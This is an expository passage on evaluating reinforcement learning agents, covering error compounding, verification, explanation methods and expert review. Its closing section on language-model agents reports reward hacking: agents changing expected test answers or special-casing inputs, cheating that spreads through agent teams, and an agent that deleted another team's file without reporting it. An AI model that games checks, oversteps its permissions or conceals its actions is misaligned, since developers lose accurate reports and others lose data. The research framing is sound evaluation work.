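The table shows the effect for a hypothetical agent that errs on 0.1% of familiar steps. It gives the average number of errors per episode, depending on what happens after the first error.

| After an error | 100 steps | 200 steps |
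|---|---|---|
| The agent recovers at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The agent is lost and errs at every later step | 4.9 | 18.8 |

If the episode is twice as long, the agent that recovers makes twice as many errors, while the agent that doesn't makes almost four times as many. Both agents would score 99.9% on a test of familiar situations.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen in a racing game whose track floats in space. They trained a program to copy a human driver's steering, and training on more laps did not reduce its falls. The human's laps were all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. In a Super Mario game, the learner copied a planning program instead of a human. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner often got stuck when it ended up right against one.

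Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. After 15 rounds the racing program no longer fell off. Because $\varepsilon$ is now measured in the situations the learner reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This is a big improvement when the expert can recover quickly, but $u$ can be as large as $T$ when recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid the $T^2$ growth in the worst case.

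Robot developers sometimes have a robot carry out several actions before it consults its policy again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains the usual reasoning that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. But the robot can't react to anything that happens between decisions.

Reinforcement learning agents practise in the situations they reach themselves, so they are less exposed to this problem while conditions stay the same. It returns when conditions change, and it also affects any test that uses situations someone else reached. For example, good results on clinicians' records show only how a sepsis policy would treat patients whom clinicians had treated up to that point. After a day of the policy's own doses, the patients might be in a different state.

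### What one decision is worth

Reviewers need to know how much a questionable decision contributes to the overall result. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) used to analyse training methods in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives this contribution exactly. The difference in return between the policy under review, $\pi$, and a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, equals the sum of the advantages of all the actions that $\pi$ takes. Each advantage is the change in return from taking that action instead of the reference policy's own choice, if the reference policy takes over afterwards.

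In the notation of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, with slightly different labels,

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $V$ is the expected discounted return from the start of the episode, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in situation $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)$ is the advantage. Without discounting, the right-hand side is the expected sum of the advantages over the episode.

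To see why this works, suppose the reference policy plays a whole episode. If $\pi$ plays the first step instead, the return changes by the advantage of that step. Each further step that $\pi$ takes over adds the advantage of that step, until $\pi$ plays the whole episode.

The defender that keeps its server offline restores it 24 times, for a total of 720 minutes offline. The best policy patches the hole at the first alert, which takes the server offline for 120 minutes. Each of the defender's first 20 restores adds 30 minutes offline and only postpones the patch, so each has an advantage of −30 minutes. At the twenty-first alert, only four alerts remain, including that one. Four restores take no longer than one patch, so the last four restores lose no time. The 20 losses of 30 minutes add up to 600 minutes, which is the difference between the two policies.

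So sound steps do add up to a sound strategy if each step is judged by everything that follows from it. The reviewer who approved all 24 restores judged each by its immediate effect. Few reviewers can do otherwise, because they don't know the best policy or what will happen later. The lemma's result also depends on the reward function. If that function leaves out time offline, none of those 600 minutes will count.

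The formula has two factors, how often the policy reaches a situation and how much its action loses there. Here are three invented mistakes by a network defender:

| Mistake | Times per episode | Points lost each time | Points lost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans a quiet host for no reason | 50 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Restores a user host too late | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Leaves the main server open when the attacker is one host away | 0.002 | 300 | 0.6 |

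The last mistake is the least important on average because the attacker gets that close in only one episode in 500. Against a stronger attacker that gets there in one episode in 20, the same mistake loses 15 points per episode and matters more than the others, although the policy hasn't changed. How often a situation comes up also depends on the policy's other decisions. For example, restoring user hosts faster would keep more attackers away from the server.

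Kakade and Langford pointed out that average return barely changes when a policy improves in situations it seldom reaches, even when those improvements are necessary for a near-optimal result. In one of their examples, an agent learns in a world with two states. As it improves in one state, it visits the other less and less, until the probability of being there falls from 0.2 to about one in ten million. Learning in that state almost stops, and the average reward stalls. Kakade and Langford proposed starting the agent from a more even spread of states. Testers do much the same when they use search-based testing to start a policy in situations where a wrong action is fatal.

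### Proving that a policy obeys a rule

Tests cover only the situations someone runs. Formal verification is meant to prove that a policy obeys a rule in every situation within a defined set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts verification methods by whether the rule concerns one step or many and whether the guarantee is absolute or probabilistic.

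| | Formal guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **Stepwise property** | No observation in the set leads to an unsafe action | The chance of an unsafe action is below a stated limit |
| **Multi-step property** | No trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state | The chance that a trajectory breaks the rule is below a stated limit |

One of their examples is a robot that can move forward, left or right. The stepwise property is that it never chooses "forward" when there is an obstacle directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. Let $f$ be the neural network, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of possible sensor readings in that position, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of outputs in which "forward" scores highest. The policy violates the property if

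$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

One way to check this is to write the network and the violation as constraints and have a solver look for an $x$ that satisfies them all. The solver either finds a counterexample, which is useful for debugging, or proves that none exists. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Another way is to calculate bounds on the network's output. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between 0 and 2, and the lead of "turn" over "forward" is $a - b$, where $a = \max(x, 0)$ and $b = \max(x-1, 0)$. Then $a$ is between 0 and 2 and $b$ is between 0 and 1, so the lead is between −1 and 2. These bounds don't rule out a negative lead, which would mean that the robot drives forward. They are too loose because they allow $a$ to be small while $b$ is large, which can't happen. If the verifier splits the input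 range at 1, the lead is between 0 and 1 in the lower half and between 0 and 2 in the upper half, so it is never negative. Large networks may need a huge number of such splits.

Probabilistic methods are often much faster than exact ones. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for mapping all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method they developed themselves found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Such a map is a good guide to where a policy needs more training, but it doesn't prove the policy is safe, because the missing 10% is also unsafe.

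A multi-step proof has to cover the environment as well as the policy. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and, at each step, computes which actions the policy could take and which states could follow. To keep the calculation manageable, it usually replaces each set with a simpler, slightly larger one, and the excess accumulates. If each step made the set just 10% too wide, it would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps and would probably include unsafe states that the policy can never reach. Splitting the set into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds but multiplies the computation. Rules written in temporal logic add more computation because the verifier also has to track how far each rule has progressed.

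One way to avoid this growth is to find a set of safe states that the policy can never leave. If every action the policy takes from inside the set leads to another state in the set, a one-step check is enough to prove that the policy stays safe for any number of steps. Control engineers define such sets with barrier functions. For learned policies, developers often have to learn the barrier function too, and then verify it.

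Most available tools check single steps. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, and the stepwise benchmarks they report use small networks for tasks such as balancing a pole, whereas AlphaStar had 139 million weights. Policies with a memory, as AlphaStar had, are harder still to verify because the verifier has to determine which memory states could actually occur.

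Every multi-step proof also depends on a model of the environment that is right, or at least allows for everything the real environment might do. On the original attack schedule, a verifier could prove that Agent B never leaves the server compromised for more than one step in a row. Agent A would fail that test, since it waits for a second bad reading. But if the attacks come one step later, B leaves the server compromised for five steps at a time, and the proof holds only for the model. A stepwise proof needs no model of the environment, but it covers only the readings in the chosen set and doesn't show how often they occur.

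People also have to choose which properties the verifier checks. Subject-matter experts have to say what must never happen, developers have to translate that into sets of observations and outputs, and the system's owner has to decide which properties are worth the effort of proving. Any of them can get it wrong. A proof that the defender restores its server after every alert would be correct, but the server would still be offline for half the day. Requiring a proof that a sepsis policy never leaves very low blood pressure untreated would impose a rule that clinicians broke more than half the time, perhaps for good reasons.

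### Which faults need both levels

Tests of single decisions can alone reveal a dangerous action in a rare situation, if someone thinks to set up that situation. Measures of overall strategy can reveal a reasonable action that the policy repeats too often. Either level can expose Agent B if the tester varies the readings or the attack times, but finding other faults takes evidence from both levels.

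| Fault | What single decisions show | What whole episodes show |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations | Where the policy first goes wrong | Which situations follow, and whether it recovers |
| Fast execution that hides a weak plan | Which actions depend on speed | Whether the agent still wins when its speed is limited |
| Odd moves that may not matter | How much each one loses | How often they occur |
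| Justified steps with a high total cost | Which alternative would have avoided the cost | How large the total is |

In the last case, a tester would see the problem from a behaviour measure such as hours offline per day, but not that patching would fix it. To learn that, the tester can replay the day in a simulator, hand control to another policy at different points and compare the totals, as in the explanation of the lemma. This works only if the other policy is better, because one that also restores after every alert will give the same 12 hours wherever it takes over.

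## What explanations and expert review reveal

Replaying a defender's day with another policy shows the penalty for each restore, but it doesn't show why the agent chose to restore. Researchers have built many methods to explain such choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and describes a common distinction between local explanations, which concern one choice of action, and global explanations, which concern the whole policy. Policy graphs and clip summaries are global explanations.

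Few papers on explaining reinforcement learning test their explanations with people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 74 such papers, only 16 of which included a user study.

### What a reviewer can see about one decision

A saliency map is a picture of what the agent observed, coloured to show which parts influenced its action most. To make one, a program alters each small part of the observation in turn, runs the policy on the altered version and measures how much the output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists several ways to alter an image, such as blurring a region or painting over an object with the background colour.

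Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, measure the influence of whole objects in a similar way. In simplified notation, the influence of object $i$ in situation $s$ is

$$I_i = D_{JS}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s^{-i})\big]$$

Here $s^{-i}$ is the same situation with object $i$ hidden, and $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The influence is zero if hiding the object does not change the agent's choice.

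The two invented network defenders show a weakness of this approach. Suppose a program flips one of the defender's two readings at a time and checks whether the action changes. When both readings show a compromise, flipping either one stops Agent A from restoring, so both readings are salient. Flipping a reading never affects Agent B. But when both readings are clean, flipping one doesn't affect Agent A either, because A restores only when both readings are bad, so the readings would look unimportant for both agents.

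A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would change the action. On the same quiet step, Agent A would restore if both readings showed a compromise, and Agent B would restore if the step number were a multiple of five. A reviewer who saw Agent B's explanation would immediately know that something was wrong.

The third kind of explanation splits the expected return into its parts, an approach called reward decomposition. If the reward has several components, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each, and these add up to the total:

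$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

An invented example shows why the split is useful. A defender has an alert and expects these returns:

| Action | Part from compromised hosts | Part from restore penalties | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore now | −3 | −9 | −12 |
| Wait | −7 | −4 | −11 |

The defender waits because its estimated total reward is −11 for waiting and −12 for restoring. It estimates that waiting will lose four more points to compromised hosts but avoid five points in restore penalties. The totals alone don't show this tradeoff and might suggest that the alert is harmless. A security expert who sees the breakdown might object to the size of the penalty. However, the figures in the breakdown are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong, and the table omits anything the reward function omits.

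Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer, which lets users ask why the agent took an action, why it didn't take another one, and when it takes a given action. It trains a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on features of the situation, to imitate the policy, then uses the tree to answer the questions. In one demonstration, a warehouse robot that can carry two boxes delivers them one at a time. A user who asks when the robot picks up a box learns that it does so only when it is carrying nothing. As with a policy graph, the answer describes an imitation, so it is reliable only where the tree matches the policy.

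### Saliency maps and untested stories

A saliency map shows which parts of an observation matter, and people readily add their own explanation of why. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. Those papers made 46 such claims. All of them equated the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also included an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims seem impossible to test, such as one that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

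Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game and making new saliency maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel so that the ball can reach the top layers. The map was bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

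The other two stories came from Amidar, a maze game with enemies. On the saliency map, the score display was often as bright as the agent's character, so the agent might have been using the score as a guide. The researchers froze the display, made it count down, reset it at intervals or filled it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the display's brightness on the map hardly changed, so the map did not predict how the agent would behave.

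Enemies close to the agent also looked brighter. In a recording of 1,000 frames, one enemy's brightness had a correlation of −0.275 with its distance from the agent, which fits that impression. But when the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was only −0.028.

These experiments covered only two games and one learning algorithm, so some of the 46 claims may well be true, but hardly anyone had checked them. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

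One developer whom Wu and colleagues interviewed had done roughly that. A saliency map suggested that a StarCraft agent was responding to useless background information. The developer suspected a misleading reward, changed the algorithm and found that this worked. This is a fair defence of the maps as a debugging aid, since the developer could soon test the explanation. Another possible defence is that saliency maps, whatever their logical weaknesses, help people judge agents in practice.

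### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this second defence with 133 people recruited online. They trained three agents to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One was rewarded with the normal score, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Each participant saw short clips of five moments from each agent's play.

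The experiment varied how the moments were chosen and whether the clips had saliency maps, which gave four groups of 33 or 34 people. The moments were chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, which favours states where the agent's value estimates differ most between actions.

Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose which agent in each pair they would want to play on their behalf. The researchers knew each agent's reward and average score, so they could grade the answers.

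People who saw the selected moments identified the important objects significantly better than people who saw random ones. Without saliency maps, they were also better at picking the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any result. Weak evidence suggested that the maps helped people describe strategies in words, but only when they saw the selected moments. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, and some found them confusing. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps were hard to follow in moving video and unfamiliar to people without training.

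Towers and colleagues set a harder task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. A hundred people from an online panel saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision and had to say which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

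| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Participants' own ratings were a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them. They rated the video and the sentence almost equally for understanding, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. People who felt very confident when given the sentence did worse than chance. The reward forecast got the lowest rating for understanding but came second in accuracy.

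The forecast's second place also needs careful interpretation. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and they did so half the time. Their accuracy for the other three goals was about 30%. Saliency maps misled people, because the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

The median participant finished the survey in 14 minutes, and several said the instructions or explanations confused them. Professional reviewers would have more training and time, but the extra time alone may not help much, since participants who took longer were only slightly more accurate. Towers and colleagues also point out that their agents sometimes played badly, and a badly executed plan is harder to recognise.

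### After-Action Review for AI

Explanations may also be less useful than hoped because reviewers have no method for using them. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) warn that people who review an agent without a rigorous process may reach very different assessments of it. Dodge and colleagues adapted a debriefing method that the US Army developed to assess soldiers' decisions in training.

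Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, describe seven steps for a facilitator and one or more assessors:

1. The facilitator describes the task.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
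6. An assessor writes down the lessons from that decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws lessons from the whole set.

In the studies, people reviewed an agent playing Tug-of-War, a two-lane StarCraft game. At the third step of the review, they predicted the agent's next purchase before the replay showed it. They then watched the replay, described what they saw and suggested why it happened. Only then were they shown an explanation, a tree of the purchases the agent had considered and the future it predicted for each.

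A long game contains too many decisions to review in this way, so Tabatabai and colleagues extended the method to three levels:

| Level | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Episode | Looks at charts of the whole game and picks the decisions worth investigating |
| Decision | Predicts what the agent should do at one of those points, then watches what it does |
| Explanation | Follows the agent's predictions through the tree and looks for errors |

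The paper illustrates the procedure with an imaginary reviewer and a real agent that lost a game. The charts show the agent's lower base suddenly losing health. Going back two rounds, the reviewer finds that the enemy bought nine marines for the lower lane, while the agent had predicted a single unit of another type. The reviewer expects the agent to defend that lane, but it buys troops for the upper one. One round later, the tree contains two purchases that differ by only one marine, the weakest kind of troop. The agent gave one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. This is almost certainly a prediction error, and a reviewer who watched only the replay would have missed it. The paper doesn't test whether real reviewers would follow the same path.

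Early studies of the original procedure relied mainly on participants' comments. In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) reported both strengths and weaknesses of the procedure. Participants told Dodge and colleagues that the steps helped them organise their thoughts, and some used explanations of the agent's predictions to prove those predictions wrong.

Khanna and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with people who knew this type of game. Everyone could see the replay and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only one group followed the review steps. That group found significantly more of the bugs, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real bugs. They were more likely to find each bug, almost six times as likely on average. Because both groups had the same explanations, the difference must come from the review steps.

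This is some of the best evidence that expert review can work, but it covers a narrow kind of fault. In this experiment, a bug meant an error visible in the explanation, like the impossible predictions in the CheckList study of the same game, and such errors don't always lead to bad purchases. Participants also reviewed decisions that the researchers already knew contained bugs, so they didn't have to search a long game for them. The explanations also came from the agent's search tree, which a PPO policy lacks.

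The steps can be used more widely. *How Far Are We?* (2023) adapted them for students to assess the faults of generative AI.

### Finding planted faults

A researcher who plants a fault in an agent knows what reviewers should find and can count how many find it. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) did this in *ASQ-IT* with an agent that drives on a simulated highway. Their tool lets users request clips of particular situations instead of watching a preselected summary. Users describe a clip's start, its end and what happens in between using drop-down menus. For example, they could request clips that start with the car in lane 1 behind another vehicle and end with it in lane 4. The software translates the request into temporal logic and searches the recorded episodes for matches.

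Forty people with no background in AI first tried the menus. They matched requests with clips or descriptions, choosing from four options each time. In four of the six tasks, about 90% answered correctly, and in all six they did significantly better than guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip.

For the fault-finding study, the researchers joined two policies. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as entering lane 2 in a certain position relative to another car. The second took over from there and, in one version, tried to hit other cars. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS.

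When choosing among four possible triggers, all eight ASQ-IT users eliminated the wrong ones by asking for clips of each. The five HIGHLIGHTS viewers mostly chose the trigger they had seen most often. The participants then watched two clips of the second faulty agent, proposed a trigger without a list of options, and used their tool to check it.

| Result of checking | ASQ-IT, 8 people | HIGHLIGHTS, 5 people |
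|---|---|---|
| Changed their hypothesis | 6 | 1 |
| Changed it and scored higher | 4 | 0 |
| Changed it and scored lower | 0 | 1 |

Five ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger at some point, and four submitted it as their answer. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS viewers had the right idea but rejected it for one that was only partly right. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) discuss the published study and note that the HIGHLIGHTS viewers may have started with better guesses than the ASQ-IT users. The advantage of asking for clips appeared only when people checked their guesses.

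The groups are very small. If the tool had no effect on whether people changed their minds, a difference at least as large as six out of eight versus one out of five would occur about one time in ten. The result is plausible, because it is hard to rule out a trigger without seeing it, but a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

Wu and colleagues planted faults in individual decisions instead. Their system, LangXRL, shows a replay of the agent and explains each action in a sentence, such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its action changes. The researchers overrode ten decisions per task in recordings of agents driving cars or fighting battles in StarCraft. Seven developers then looked for abnormal decisions.

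With LangXRL, the developers found 61 of the 70 decisions planted in the driving task (ten per developer), or 87.1%. With an older system that wrote explanations in plain text, they found 66.2%. They also used LangXRL to report 33 decisions that had not been planted, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal. When the researchers corrected all the reported decisions, the agents' success rate rose from 20.6% to 62.3%.

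These measured detections are more useful than ratings, but each developer used both systems, so practice with one may have helped with the other. LangXRL also had an interactive display that the older system lacked, which may account for some of the gain. The two percentages may not have the same basis, because 66.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of decisions out of 70.

The planted faults may also have been unusually easy to find. An override replaces the policy's choice with a different action, so the action no longer fits the explanation. One participant described using this mismatch as a clue, reasoning that something must have gone wrong if the system highlights a unit's low health but the unit attacks. If the policy had learned the mistake, the explanation would fit the action. The 27 unplanned discoveries are therefore better evidence for real reviews, though nobody knows how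 many similar faults the developers missed.

Counterfactual pictures, which show altered scenes in which the agent would have acted differently, have also helped people find a planted fault. Rachum and colleagues describe a study by Olson and colleagues in which a Space Invaders agent couldn't see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw the pictures.

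### What developers and subject-matter experts notice

None of these studies gave developers and subject-matter experts the same faults to find, so any comparison of the two groups is indirect. The developers in the LangXRL research were good at tracing odd behaviour to a cause in the system. One noticed that StarCraft agents rarely used information more than three steps old and suggested changing the part of the network that stores memories. Another had found from an explanation that a car treated roundabouts as intersections with missing traffic lights, and built a separate module for roundabouts.

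Developers are less reliable at judging what the agent should have done. One developer told Wu and colleagues that it is hard to tell a bad decision from a correct but sophisticated one. Developers may also not know the task well, like the students in the CheckList study who wrote some wrong rules for a game that was new to them.

Subject-matter experts can supply that missing knowledge, as clinicians did when they defined four hazards for sepsis treatment. There is less evidence on what experts gain from explanations. Mishra and colleagues worked for several weeks with three researchers in HIV and vaccines, none of whom knew reinforcement learning. For simulated HIV patients, the agent could recommend either of two types of drug, both, or neither. Someone who knew the software operated it while the three researchers decided what to look at.

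All three found PolicyExplainer easier to use than an older tool that answered in text. Two thought the questions helped them consider alternatives. They asked for more annotations, confidence values instead of expected returns, and a way to let doctors' responses change the policy. Nobody planted a fault or counted the bad recommendations the experts noticed, so the study is evidence that they liked the tool but doesn't show whether it helps them find dangerous treatment.

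One of the researchers saw tidy clusters of patients on the screen and took them as a sign that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. This may be right, but it is the same kind of untested interpretation that Atrey and colleagues found in papers on saliency maps. A developer could test it in minutes by comparing the agent's choices for pairs of similar patients, and the expert could say which differences between patients ought to matter. Developers and experts are likely to be more effective reviewing together than separately.

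A handful of reviewers can also miss a fault by chance. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a fault and they work independently, three reviewers will all miss it 34% of the time, and eight will all miss it 6% of the time. The true risk is probably higher, because reviewers who see the same explanation tend to overlook the same things.

### Hindsight and over-trust

Once people know how an episode ended, they tend to see the outcome as more predictable than it was. A reviewer may blame a decision that was reasonable at the time because a patient died or an attacker took over a server, or excuse a reckless one because it turned out well. After-Action Review partly guards against this by asking reviewers for a prediction before the replay. But Khanna and colleagues tested the procedure as a whole, so their result doesn't show how much the prediction contributed.

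The three-level version brings back some hindsight, because its imaginary reviewer starts with a game the agent lost and looks for the cause. That is sensible for diagnosing a known failure, but when the question is whether to deploy an agent, reviewers should also see successful episodes and judge the decisions before they learn the results. Otherwise they will overlook agents that make bad decisions and still succeed.

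Over-trust is a harder problem because explanations can cause it. In Mishra and colleagues' study, all ten computer science students gave PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for increasing their trust in a simulated taxi. The researchers didn't test whether the agent deserved that trust, or whether the students could tell a good agent from a bad one. A developer told Wu and colleagues that users who lack patience or background knowledge tend to rely too much on the explanation.

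Confidence was a better guide in the ASQ-IT study, where people could test their ideas. Six of the eight users adjusted their confidence in a justified direction, four of them by lowering it. But one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. Amitai and colleagues treat these changes cautiously because the group was small and people differ widely in how they report confidence.

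Developers could measure over-trust by planting a few known faults in the episodes reviewers see. If reviewers miss half of them, their approval of the other episodes is correspondingly weaker evidence that those episodes are free of faults, however confident the reviewers feel.

### A proposal to score explanations by repairs

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would test whether an explanation helps someone fix a broken agent, instead of asking people how well they understand the agent. To keep costs down, a language model that can write and run code would make the repairs, although a person could do the same task.

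The plan is to take a working agent, introduce a fault and hand the broken agent to the language model along with one explanation method. The model can use the method as often as it likes within a budget, form hypotheses, change the code and retrain the agent. Possible faults include:

| Task | Fault |
|---|---|
| Collecting treasure on a 6 × 6 grid | A discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so the agent settles for small treasures nearby |
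| Cooling a data centre | A temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high |
| Cooling a data centre | Training on summer weather, then use in winter |
| Controlling traffic lights | Training on quiet traffic, then use at rush hour |
| Controlling traffic lights | A reward that encourages rapid switching, which raises throughput for a moment while queues grow |

If $P$ is an agent's performance on the task, the repair score is

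$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. Suppose the clean agent scores 100, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 60. The repair score is then 0.5. If the same language model reaches 0.4 without any explanation, the method gets credit for only 0.1. At the other extreme, the researchers would also simply describe the fault to the model, to see how much of the difficulty lies in diagnosis and how much in the repair itself.

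Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause. Atrey and colleagues' experiments make this plausible. But the benchmark is still a plan, and the paper contains no results. The researchers want to run a pilot before deciding how many repeats each combination needs beyond a minimum of six.

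They also list several weaknesses of the design. A language model may benefit from explanations that people find useless, or get nothing from ones that people find useful. The model may also recognise textbook faults from its training data without an explanation. The score depends on how well each method is documented, and the planted faults may differ from those in real systems.

The largest gap for deployment decisions is that the language model is told from the start that the agent is broken, while a reviewer has to decide whether there is a fault at all. Testing some working agents as well would show how often an explanation leads to a false alarm and how often it reassures someone about a faulty agent.

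## Agents built on language models

The language model that would make the repairs in the EvalXRL plan is also an agent, and someone has to check its behaviour too. A language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out its commands, such as running code or searching the web, and returns the results as text. They often train it further by reinforcement learning, using another program to check its output. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples of such programs.

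The earlier terms carry over with small changes:

| Term | Network defender | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Readings from the network | The instructions and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier commands |
| Step | One action, such as a restore | One message or tool call |
| Episode | A fixed number of steps | One whole task, such as fixing a bug |
| Average return | Mean total reward | Pass rate |

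A tool call is a command such as "run the tests" or "delete this file". The network chooses each fragment of text separately, so a single call consists of many tiny actions, but reviewers judge the call as a unit. They examine micro behaviour when they ask whether one deletion was reasonable, and macro behaviour when they look for habits such as declaring work finished without checking it.

If a pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, the average return over $N$ tasks is the pass rate $\hat{p}$. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck, is about

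$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{N}}$$

For a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 tasks and 2.2 with 500. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. But extra samples don't help if the judge is measuring the wrong thing. In another of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Passing a task by altering its tests

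Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that counts the days between two dates. The function ignores leap years, so it returns 365 for 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025. A test that expects 366 fails. The agent can make it pass in at least three ways:

| What the agent does | Tests as the agent left them | Original tests | New test with 2028 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the leap-year rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |
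| Changes the expected answer in the test to 365 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Makes the function return 366 for that one pair of dates | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If scoring uses the tests as the agent left them, all three pass. Running the original tests catches the altered test, but catching the special case requires testing with dates the agent hasn't seen.

A reader of the transcript (the written record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results) can see the edit to the test file from a single step. But a rule against editing tests would be too crude, because tests can be wrong. If the test had expected 367, correcting it would have been sensible, as long as the agent told the developer.

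### What counts as cheating, and how often it happens

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting that the test was wrong. It could also cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade but which would have raised its ordinary pass rate.

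Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. The teams' instructions included a sentence telling them that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the increase to that sentence rather than to teamwork. When single agents got the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%).

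Teammates did influence agents that saw them cheat. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who plans to deploy agents in teams therefore can't rely on testing one agent at a time.

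The security company Gray Swan uses a broader definition of cheating that includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

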